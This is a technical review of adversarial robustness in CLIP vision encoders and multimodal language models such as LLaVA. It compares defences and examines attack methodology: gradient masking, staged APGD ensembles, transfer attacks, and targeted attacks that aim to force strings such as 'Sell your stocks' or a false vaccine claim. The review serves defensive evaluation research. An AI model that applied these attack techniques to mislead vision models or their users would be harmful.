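In general, if the first feature matches the label with probability $p$, a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. This limit comes from the data distribution, so more training data doesn't raise it. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, under slightly stronger conditions, ordinary training of a linear classifier on this kind of data gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

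Their evidence that real images work this way is weaker. On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive features, while an adversarially trained one did not. Ordinary training on only the more predictive features also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weaker features back raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. These results match the theory, but they come from linear classifiers of handwritten digits, which are much simpler than CLIP.

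### How far apart the classes are

The conflict is even starker in the striped distribution of Zhang and colleagues, because every input lies within ε of a point where the correct label changes. Training with the TRADES loss leads to a perfectly accurate classifier with no robustness when the penalty weight is very small, and to a classifier that gives every input the same label when the weight is very large.

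The result depends on how narrow the stripes are. If they were 10ε wide, only about 20% of inputs would lie within ε of a boundary between stripes. The accurate classifier would then have about 80% robust accuracy, compared with 50% for the constant one, so it would be both more accurate and more robust. In this example, accuracy and robustness conflict only when the stripes are not much wider than ε.

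Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real image classes are that close. They call a dataset r-separated if images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, so that balls of radius $r$ around them don't overlap. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance. These are the smallest distances, rounded to whole pixel levels:

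| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26/255 | 188/255 | 207/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54/255 | 56/255 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 24/255 | 28/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1/255 | 46/255 | 57/255 |

Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, including three of SVHN's 73,257 training images. In the remaining data, any two images with different labels are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. In Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of ImageNet's classes, the gap would be wide enough even for attacks of 16/255, the top of the range in work on CLIP.

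They then prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any r-separated distribution. For each class $i$, with $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ as the set of all its possible images, the classifier computes

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)})$$

and picks the class with the smallest value. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. An attack of size $r$ can change each distance by at most $r$, so the image never gets closer to a wrong class than to its own. With the CIFAR-10 distances, $r$ would be about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't inherent and comes from current training methods.

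The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a realistic amount of data. The classifier in the proof has to know the distance to every possible image of a class, and a developer has only training images. Replacing $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ with those gives a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, which performs poorly on photographs.

The measured distances are also weak evidence against an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. Two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one value, which is enough for a large ℓ∞ distance. Inputs sampled from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would also be far apart. With 10,000 noisy features, even the closest pair among 50,000 inputs would typically differ by about 4 in at least one feature, while the theorem requires a gap of only 0.12 at ε = 0.06. Yet no classifier can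 have 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy on that distribution.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They argue that images close to another class must be rare because the test sets contain none. But samples of the constructed data contain no close pairs either, even though robustness and accuracy certainly conflict there.

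Their experiments are stronger evidence than the distances. PGD-AT, TRADES and robust self-training produced the smoothest and most robust networks they tested, but all three did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training and improved both clean and robust test accuracy. Because an ordinary remedy for overfitting raised both, at least some of the lost accuracy was avoidable.

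### Learning from too few examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, even on simple data. A linear classifier illustrates why. Suppose each input has 100,000 features, and each feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label.

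With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 100,000 terms, so clean accuracy is already 99.9%. It doesn't cancel for the attacker, because the damage from an ℓ∞ attack grows with the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes that sum large. These are the results at ε = 0.25:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
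|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | About half |
| 16 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A shortage of data can therefore make a classifier fragile even when the distribution allows a robust one. This doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues explain this using linear regression in which the true function has no error on clean or altered inputs.

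In a small numerical example, the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 1. Many weight vectors fit this point. The analysis uses the one with the smallest norm, (0, 0, 1), as a stand-in for the tendency of large models to learn some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

Once we add the example (1, 1, 0), again with its correct value of 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has moved closer to its true value, but the second, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.5. If ordinary test inputs have a variance of 1 along the first feature and 10 along the second, the extra example raises the expected squared error on them from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, even though its value was correct.

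Adversarial training adds many examples close to the training images, which can distort the model elsewhere in the same way. Enough varied data removes the problem. A third example, (1, 0, 0), would determine all three weights and reduce the error to zero. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. They infer that it might disappear with unlimited data.

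In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when the training set was large. They suggest that perturbed images act as extra data when data is scarce, and that the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy appears only when a normally trained model has enough data to use weakly predictive features well.

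Differences in training settings may explain part of the disagreement, since the improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. But the two theories also predict different results as data grows. The loss in clean accuracy should level off above zero if weak features cause it, and vanish if a shortage of data does. We can't tell which will happen from a curve that stops at CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

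### How robust self-training reduces the loss

Robust self-training keeps a robust model's predictions on extra unlabelled images close to those of an ordinary model.

In the regression example, this means choosing, among all weights that fit both examples, those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs stay closest to the original model's. The unlabelled inputs reveal that the second feature varies much more than the first, so changing its weight would alter predictions the most. The method therefore puts most of the change into the first weight:

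| Training | Weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One example | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Extra example added | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 |
| Extra example and robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression this method never has a higher clean error than ordinary training and reaches the lowest possible robust error. On CIFAR-10, it outperformed plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. It helped most with few labelled images, when plain adversarial training did the most harm. It also helped against image rotations and shifts.

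This is good evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the loss in clean accuracy in real networks. But the improvement is measured against plain adversarial training, so it doesn't show that the loss relative to ordinary training disappears.

### Whether scale removes the loss

If too little data were the only reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, training on billions of images should almost eliminate the drop. In the AdvXL experiments, larger models and datasets raised both clean and robust accuracy, so a gain in one evidently doesn't require a fixed loss in the other. But normally trained models also improve with scale, so the drop has to be measured against one trained on similar data.

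By that standard, scale hasn't removed the loss in clean accuracy. ΔCLIP still trails a comparable ordinary model on ImageNet, and its smaller number of training samples doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. It lost nothing on matching COCO images to captions and by far the most on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. This pattern seems to fit a loss of weak features better than a general shortage of data, if difficult photographs are the ones that require those features.

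### Early and late layers in CLIP

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pre-training, even when the training images are unaltered. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in CLIP robustness is gained and where knowledge is lost. Starting at the input, they replaced the parts of the original encoder one after another with those of an encoder fine-tuned with FARE.

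Most of the measured robustness came from the embedding layer, which turns each patch of pixels into a vector, and the first attention module, which lets patches exchange information. Replacing only the embedding layer with FARE's raised robust accuracy on Caltech256 from 0% to 55.0% at 4/255, and adding FARE's first attention module raised it to 80.7%. The many remaining layers added little. The pattern was the same with TeCoA's layers and on four other datasets of common objects.

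Nie and colleagues found two changes in these early parts:

- FARE's embedding layer responds more strongly to low frequencies, meaning broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, and less to fine pixel-level variation. It acts somewhat like a blur.
- The first attention module gives almost the same output for every image. Between two unrelated photographs, the cosine similarity of its outputs is 0.37 in the original CLIP but 0.985 with FARE and 0.98 with TeCoA.

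Information about the image still passes through, because each block adds the attention output to its input instead of replacing it. An attacker can do little to change an attention output that hardly depends on the image, but such an output also can't pick out edges and textures. Later blocks seem to do some of this instead, since the third to sixth blocks of the robust encoders resemble the first block of the original.

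On common objects, clean accuracy dropped while the early layers were changing and then levelled off. On specialized datasets of flowers, food and cars, it kept falling as the deeper layers changed, and robust accuracy fell too. Changes to the early layers thus seem to trade clean accuracy for robustness, while changes to the deeper layers seem to reduce both on the specialized datasets, which Nie and colleagues attribute to overfitting to ImageNet.

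Lost accuracy may depend more on which layers' weights move than on how far the weights move in total. This could help explain why the total distance predicted lost accuracy poorly in the experiments on GRACE.

### R-Adapt

If robustness comes from the early layers, a developer could imitate those changes without altering CLIP's weights. Nie and colleagues do this with R-Adapt, which makes two additions to the frozen encoder.

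The first is a Gaussian filter on the input image. It multiplies each frequency component by $\exp(-D^2/2D_0^2)$, where $D$ is the frequency's distance from zero and $D_0$ is usually 40. The second addition changes the output $h$ of the first attention module to

$$\hat{h} = \alpha A + \beta h,$$

where $A$ is a fixed array, called the anchor, that is the same for every image. The anchor can come from three places:

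| Source of the anchor | Training needed | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP's response to a plain white image | None | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| A robust encoder's response to a white image | None beyond the robust encoder | 1.2 | 0 |
| Optimization on attacked images (R-Adapt⁺) | 2,000 images, 10 epochs | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With β = 0, the first attention module's response to the image disappears completely. With β = −0.8, the method subtracts most of it. The published results are averages over 16 datasets, attacked at 4/255:

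| Encoder | Clean accuracy | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from CLIP | 66.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 53.8% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

By these figures, R-Adapt⁺ is more robust than FARE and loses less than three points of clean accuracy. If the figures are right, CLIP probably doesn't have to lose much accuracy to become robust. The clean figures are plausible, but there are good reasons to doubt the robust ones.

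The attacks barely affected the older methods. Under APGD, TeCoA lost 1.4 points and FARE lost 3.4. In *Robust CLIP*, with the same budget for training and attack, they lost 22 and 29 points, which was nearly half of FARE's accuracy. The difference in datasets can't plausibly explain so large a gap. APGD also did less damage than plain PGD to every version of R-Adapt in the table, although it is normally the stronger attack.

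One possible explanation is that the attacked images were computed on the original CLIP and then shown to the other encoders. That would reduce the original to 0% and barely affect robust encoders. In *Robust CLIP*, a FARE-based LLaVA had a CIDEr score of 105.3 on images attacked through an undefended LLaVA, but only 40.9 when attacked directly.

Nie and colleagues report results only for standard attacks, none of them designed against R-Adapt. Such an attack would compute gradients through the filter and the anchor and concentrate its perturbation in the frequencies the filter passes. With $D_0$ = 40, the filter passes 97% of the amplitude at $D$ = 10, 61% at 40 and 14% at 80, so it hardly weakens broad, gradual perturbations. The model behind the filter is the original CLIP, apart from one altered attention output.

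In Nie and colleagues' ablation, the filter alone raised robust accuracy on Caltech256 from 0% to 57.5%. That would be very surprising under a full white-box attack, since an attacker can easily compute gradients through a blur. The results labelled AutoAttack come from only one of its attacks, APGD with cross-entropy loss. They ran the others separately, which doesn't show how many images the model classifies correctly under every attack. Outside researchers couldn't easily check the results, because the method's GitHub repository, *R-Adapt* by Summu77, listed the code as "coming soon".

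The results on multimodal language models have a similar weakness. The attack used, V-Attack, comes from some of the same researchers and is designed to make a model misidentify one object in the image. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, undefended LLaVA still named the original object in 21.3% of its captions. R-Adapt⁺ raised this to 38.7% with an anchor trained at 4/255 and to 85.3% with one trained at 16/255. On Qwen3-VL, the rate rose from 28.7% to 76.7% with training at 4/255. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 98% throughout. But the attack is too weak to establish robustness, because even at such a large budget it left an undefended model right about a fifth of the time.

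The layer-replacement experiment used the same kind of attack, so the 55.0% and 80.7% figures may also be far too high. Replacing the deeper layers lowered clean accuracy on flowers, food and cars. That result doesn't depend on any attack, and it is direct evidence that fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge in those layers.

### Learning prompts with the weights frozen

Adversarial prompt tuning is another test of keeping CLIP's weights fixed, since it trains only a small set of added inputs. Li, Guan and colleagues introduced an early version in 2024 that learns these inputs as part of the text prompt. Other methods add them to the image, or to both the image and the text prompt.

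Liu, Liu and colleagues compared several versions with adversarial fine-tuning in the paper on their own method, Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting (CLBP). The training-based methods all trained on ImageNet for five epochs, with two PGD steps at 1/255. These are averages over seven datasets under ten-step PGD at the same budget:

| Method | What training changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
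|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Nothing | 61.3% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Encoder weights | 55.3% | 2.7% |
| TeCoA | Encoder weights | 38.3% | 23.6% |
| FARE | Encoder weights | 51.3% | 19.4% |
| AdvVP | Image prompt | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| AdvMaPLe | Text and image prompts | 53.6% | 28.1% |
| CLBP | Text prompt and networks that adjust both prompts | 64.4% | 57.7% |

AdvMaPLe has 15 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA and is also more robust, which suggests that much of TeCoA's loss comes from overwriting CLIP's weights. The exact difference is uncertain because TeCoA seems to have trained badly in this comparison, reaching only 34.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 52.5% in the experiments on GRACE.

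Freezing the weights doesn't prevent the loss of clean accuracy. AdvMaPLe still loses 7.6 points at a perturbation budget of one pixel level, and it resists the attack on only 28% of images. AdvVP also freezes the weights, yet FARE beats it on both clean accuracy and robustness. A learned prompt can still overfit to ImageNet and steer the encoder away from useful but fragile features.

CLBP appears to avoid the trade-off, with higher clean accuracy than the original CLIP and twice the robust accuracy of AdvMaPLe. In CLBP, one small network uses the class text embeddings to produce prompts for the image encoder, and another uses the resulting image embedding to adjust the text prompt for that image. The method repeats this for 32 randomly altered views of the image and combines the predictions, giving less weight to views that disagree with the rest.

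The many views probably account for much of the result. Self-calibrated Consistency, a defence that also uses 32 views but requires no training, reached 59.3% clean and 52.9% robust accuracy on the same seven datasets. Combining views can improve clean accuracy for reasons unrelated to adversarial training, so CLBP's lead over the original CLIP doesn't show that robustness came without a loss of clean accuracy.

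Liu, Liu and colleagues define a stronger attacker than most prompt-tuning work requires, one that can access every part of the defence and compute gradients through all of it. But ten PGD steps are few against a defence that uses random views, because each view gives a slightly different gradient. An attacker may need many more steps, or gradients averaged over many sets of views, to find perturbations that work on all the views.

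## How far the measured robustness holds under stronger and different attacks

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so testing a model with an additional attack can lower the figure but never raise it. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before any attack. One attack fools it on 30 of these images and another on 25, including 15 that are in both groups. Tested separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 50% and 55%. Together they fool the model on 40 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%.

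### Gradient masking

Under gradient masking, a model's gradients no longer lead to harmful perturbations that still exist, so gradient attacks fail even though the model isn't robust. For example, Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network withstood FGSM but not PGD.

Rescaling a model's class scores can have the same effect. Suppose a two-class model scores the correct class 0.5 higher than the wrong one, which gives the correct class a probability of 62%. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no prediction on clean or attacked images, but it widens the gap to 50 and reduces the probability of the wrong class to about 2 × 10⁻²². Single-precision arithmetic then rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1, so the gradient of the label loss is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein designed the second APGD loss in AutoAttack to avoid this problem. This loss divides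 one difference between class scores by another, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

Randomness can also disrupt an attack, as with the random views in CLBP. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to images just before an undefended LLaVA processed them, its scores under attack rose from nearly zero to about the level of robust models. The noise partly undoes the perturbation, raising the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. In their adversarially tuned model, this similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise.

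The noise still helped when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image. However, Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the noise doesn't protect against a fully adaptive white-box attacker, so its high scores don't mean the model became robust.

Two checks can reveal gradient masking. An attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't do more damage than a white-box gradient attack. Accuracy should also fall to chance as the budget grows. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so if a model still does better than chance, the attack has failed.

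The adversarially pre-trained encoders show no obvious signs of gradient masking. Malik and colleagues found that their tuned model was about as robust to C&W attacks, which optimize a different loss, as to APGD. This is only moderately reassuring, because C&W attacks also rely on gradients.

### Staged attacks on multimodal language models

Strong attacks on LLaVA are expensive because every step runs through the language model. *Robust CLIP* therefore starts with cheap attacks and saves the costly ones for images that survive. For captioning, the procedure is as follows:

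1. Run 100 iterations of APGD in half precision (16-bit arithmetic) to make one of the five human captions less likely.
2. Score the model's new caption, and stop attacking the image if its CIDEr score is below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k.
3. Repeat with the other human captions on the remaining images.
4. Attack the survivors again in single precision (32-bit arithmetic), starting from the perturbation that lowered the score most.

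Using several captions strengthens the attack because a model can describe an image correctly in many ways. If an attack only makes "a man on a sofa" less likely, the model may still output "a person sitting on a couch", which scores well. Higher precision also helps because half precision rounds gradient entries below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, so the gradient no longer indicates which way to change those pixel values.

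For question answering, the procedure attacks the five most common human answers and stops once the score is zero. It also runs attacks with "Maybe" and "Word" as target answers.

*Robust CLIP* compared the staged attack with an earlier single-precision attack on OpenFlamingo, using 200 images per dataset at 4/255:

| Encoder | Attack | COCO | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Earlier attack | 2.9 | 6.5% |
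| Original CLIP | Staged attack | 1.1 | 4.1% |
| FARE⁴ | Earlier attack | 55.6 | 29.8% |
| FARE⁴ | Staged attack | 21.7 | 21.4% |

The staged attack took 40 minutes on average, compared with just over five hours for the earlier one. Both eliminated nearly all of the undefended model's performance, but FARE⁴ appeared more than twice as robust on captioning under the earlier attack as under the staged one. Breaking an undefended model is therefore poor evidence that an attack is strong enough to test a defended one.

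### One attack against the ensemble

Malik and colleagues tested the same LLaVA models with a single APGD attack, which used one reference caption or answer, and with the staged procedure, which they call APGD-Ensemble. These are their results at 8/255, with VQA accuracy averaged over four datasets:

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, single | COCO, ensemble | VQA, single | VQA, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
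| Original CLIP L/14 | 6.34 | 1.63 | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ L/14 | 48.55 | 17.91 | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ L/14 | 38.06 | 14.96 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| AdvXL H/14 | 70.91 | 43.90 | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL L/14 without its ImageNet stage | 80.96 | 53.14 | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Compared with the single attack, the ensemble lowered the COCO scores of FARE⁴ and the AdvXL L/14 encoder by similar amounts, 31 and 28 points. But FARE⁴ started from a much lower score, so it kept only 37% of it, while the AdvXL encoder kept 66%. The AdvXL encoder scores 1.7 times as high as FARE⁴ under the single attack and three times as high under the ensemble.

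A weak attack can also hide differences in robustness. On question answering, FARE⁴ and AdvXL H/14 look equally robust under the single attack, but AdvXL leads by 7 points under the ensemble. Adversarial instruction tuning of the AdvXL L/14 model raised VQA accuracy by 1.5 points under the single attack and 4.3 under the ensemble.

The single attack left even the undefended model with 26.3% accuracy on VQAv2, while the ensemble reduced it to zero. Some defences that looked useful under weaker attacks therefore fail under stronger ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had reported that changing the prompt, for example by warning the model about possible perturbations, made undefended models more robust to a single APGD attack. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the ensemble, the gains were marginal.

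The ensemble results are still upper bounds, and robustness figures from a single attack, such as GRACE's, are less certain.

### Targeted attacks

Making a model write an exact string is harder than making it write something wrong. Wang and colleagues ran their 5,000-iteration targeted attack 60 times on each model at each budget, and it never succeeded on a robust model at 4/255. The table gives the success rates at larger budgets, along with the CIDEr scores of the captions that the models wrote under attack:

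| Model | Success, 8/255 | Success, 16/255 | CIDEr, 4/255 | CIDEr, 8/255 | CIDEr, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA⁴ | 0% | 26.7% | 65.2 | 54.5 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 1.7% | 65.0% | 80.4 | 57.9 | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 1.7% | 55.0% | 121.1 | 103.5 | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 0% | 20.0% | 113.3 | 91.3 | 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 0% | 3.3% | 107.8 | 94.5 | 37.0 |

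The 3.3% for Δ²LLaVA⁸ corresponds to two successes. The paper's more detailed breakdown lists three, which would make it 5.0%.

Adversarial instruction tuning seems to matter more in these targeted tests than in the untargeted ones. ΔCLIP alone gave little more protection than FARE⁴ at 16/255, but adding the tuning at 8/255 stopped nearly all the attacks.

A model can still describe an image incorrectly when the attack success rate is low. In one example, an attack at 8/255 tried to make LLaVA with FARE⁴ output "Sell your stocks" for a photograph of a motorcycle. The model instead reported a "Sellwood sign" at the side of the road. This counts as a failed attack, although the perturbation clearly influenced the answer.

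Wang and colleagues suggest that TeCoA⁴ resisted more attacks than FARE⁴ at 16/255 because its captions depend little on the image, which also makes them hard to control through the image. Consistent with this, TeCoA⁴ had the lowest CIDEr score of the robust models at 4/255, where no attack succeeded. At 16/255, if captions from successful attacks score about 0.7, those from failed attacks must average about 30 for TeCoA⁴ and 22 for FARE⁴. Both are far below the models' clean scores of 94.0 and 106.8, so even the failed attacks did a lot of damage. Failed attacks also damaged the captions of Δ²LLaVA⁸, which scored only 37.0 although the model almost never wrote the target string.

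At 16/255, the perturbations are no longer hard to see. Wang and colleagues found visible fragments of the target text in images attacked through Δ²LLaVA. This is some evidence against gradient masking, because the gradients produced changes that people can recognize. It also makes the test harder to interpret, since a model that repeats words visible in the image isn't entirely wrong.

### How many steps a targeted attack needs

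Whether a targeted attack succeeds depends heavily on the number of iterations. In *Robust CLIP*, 59.3% of attacks on an undefended LLaVA succeeded with 500 iterations at 2/255, and all of them succeeded with 10,000. With 10,000 iterations at 4/255, none of 150 attacks succeeded against FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴, while five succeeded against TeCoA² and three against FARE².

The results at 8/255 conflict. Wang and colleagues succeeded in one of 60 attacks on FARE⁴. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations on 25 images with three target captions each and describe the attacks on FARE⁴ as "largely successful". They also report that LLaVA with their AdvXL encoder resisted the attacks and still produced good captions.

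The extra iterations may explain the difference, but the two papers also used different models and images. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE⁴ at 336 pixels, while Wang and colleagues used the original 224-pixel version. The larger input gives the attacker 2.25 times as many pixel values to change. Until someone runs both attack lengths on the same encoder, it isn't safe to assume that FARE⁴ resists targeted attacks at 8/255.

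### Sampling error

Most attacked results for LLaVA come from 500 images per dataset. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ test questions right, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 questions and 30% accuracy, this is 4 points either way. The margin of error for a difference between two such models is about 5.7 points if they were tested on separate samples. It is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because they tend to find the same ones hard. Applying the more cautious calculation to several gains in robust accuracy gives these margins:

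| Comparison | Source | Test size | Gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔLLaVA over LLaVA with FARE⁴, VQAv2 at 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | 500 | 20.4 points | ±5.6 |
| ΔCLIP over TeCoA⁴, ImageNet at 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 17.5 points | ±4.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ over ΔLLaVA, VQAv2 at 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | 500 | 11.3 points | ±6.1 |
| Adversarial tuning of LLaVA with AdvXL L/14, four VQA datasets at 8/255 | Malik and colleagues | 2,000 | 4.3 points | ±2.8 |
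| Δ²LLaVA⁴ over ΔLLaVA, VQAv2 at 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | 500 | 2.8 points | ±6.1 |
| FARE⁴ over TeCoA⁴, thirteen datasets at 4/255 | *Robust CLIP* | 13,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.1 |

The gains from adversarial pre-training are far too large to be due to chance. Adversarial instruction tuning also seems to have a real effect on question answering, though the gain for Δ²LLaVA⁴ alone wouldn't be enough to show it. The half-point lead of FARE⁴ over TeCoA⁴ is not evidence that FARE⁴ is more robust.

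The margin of error for CIDEr scores doesn't have such a simple formula, because it depends on how much scores vary between images. If their standard deviation were 80, the margin for one model on 500 images would be 7 points. The 3- to 4-point gains from adversarial tuning on COCO could then be noise in either paper alone. But two research groups found similar gains on different models, which makes a real effect more likely.

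Differences in test conditions can matter more than sampling. *Robust CLIP* and Wang and colleagues both tested LLaVA with the same FARE⁴ encoder and the same attack procedure, but on different random images:

| Test at 4/255 | *Robust CLIP* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 40.9 | 52.8 |
| Flickr30k | 22.8 | 30.0 |
| VQAv2 | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| TextVQA | 10.9% | 10.2% |

The question-answering results are nearly identical, but the COCO scores differ by 12 points. Sampling probably isn't the only reason, because the clean COCO scores, which both papers computed on all available images, also differ, by 4 points. Comparing captioning scores across papers is therefore risky, even when the attack and budget are the same.

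Success rates in the targeted tests are even less certain. Zero successes in 60 attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The rates also depend on the target string. At 16/255, ΔLLaVA produced "Sell your stocks" in all ten attacks but never the false claim about vaccines, so the average over six strings could change considerably with a different six.

### Transferred attacks

*Robust CLIP* tested black-box attacks by perturbing COCO images against one undefended model, at 4/255, and showing them to another. Images perturbed against OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score to 25.5, and images perturbed against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's to 8.3. The two use different language models but the same CLIP vision encoder, which is evidently enough for the attack to transfer.

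These images barely affected models with TeCoA or FARE encoders. LLaVA with these encoders scored between 93.5 and 115.9, about the same as on clean images. Replacing the encoder therefore protects against attackers who prepare their images on OpenAI's CLIP, but much less against attackers who have the robust encoder's weights, which are public for both FARE and TeCoA.

Both *Robust CLIP* and Malik and colleagues report that robust encoders also reduce harmful output under image attacks.

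### Other kinds of perturbation

Almost all of these tests limit the change to each pixel value, as training did. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 could spread it over all 338,688 values of a 336-pixel image, changing each by less than one level, which is well within the 4/255 limit used in training. The same budget also allows a change of 51 levels to each of 100 values, which training didn't cover.

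Some robustness carried over to ℓ2 attacks in the largest AdvXL model, but that model is an ImageNet classifier, so the result may not apply to captioning or question answering.

An adversarial patch differs more from the training attacks. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 336-by-336-pixel image, but an attacker can change each of its 7,500 values by up to 255 levels. Training at 4/255 gives no particular reason to expect protection against such a patch, and the robust accuracies reported for FARE, ΔCLIP and the LLaVA models don't measure that protection.

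Ordinary corruptions such as fog, blur and heavy compression can also change pixel values by far more than 4 levels. Adversarially fine-tuned encoders respond less to small random noise, but that stability doesn't extend to every kind of difficult image. FARE⁴ loses most of CLIP's accuracy on the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A.
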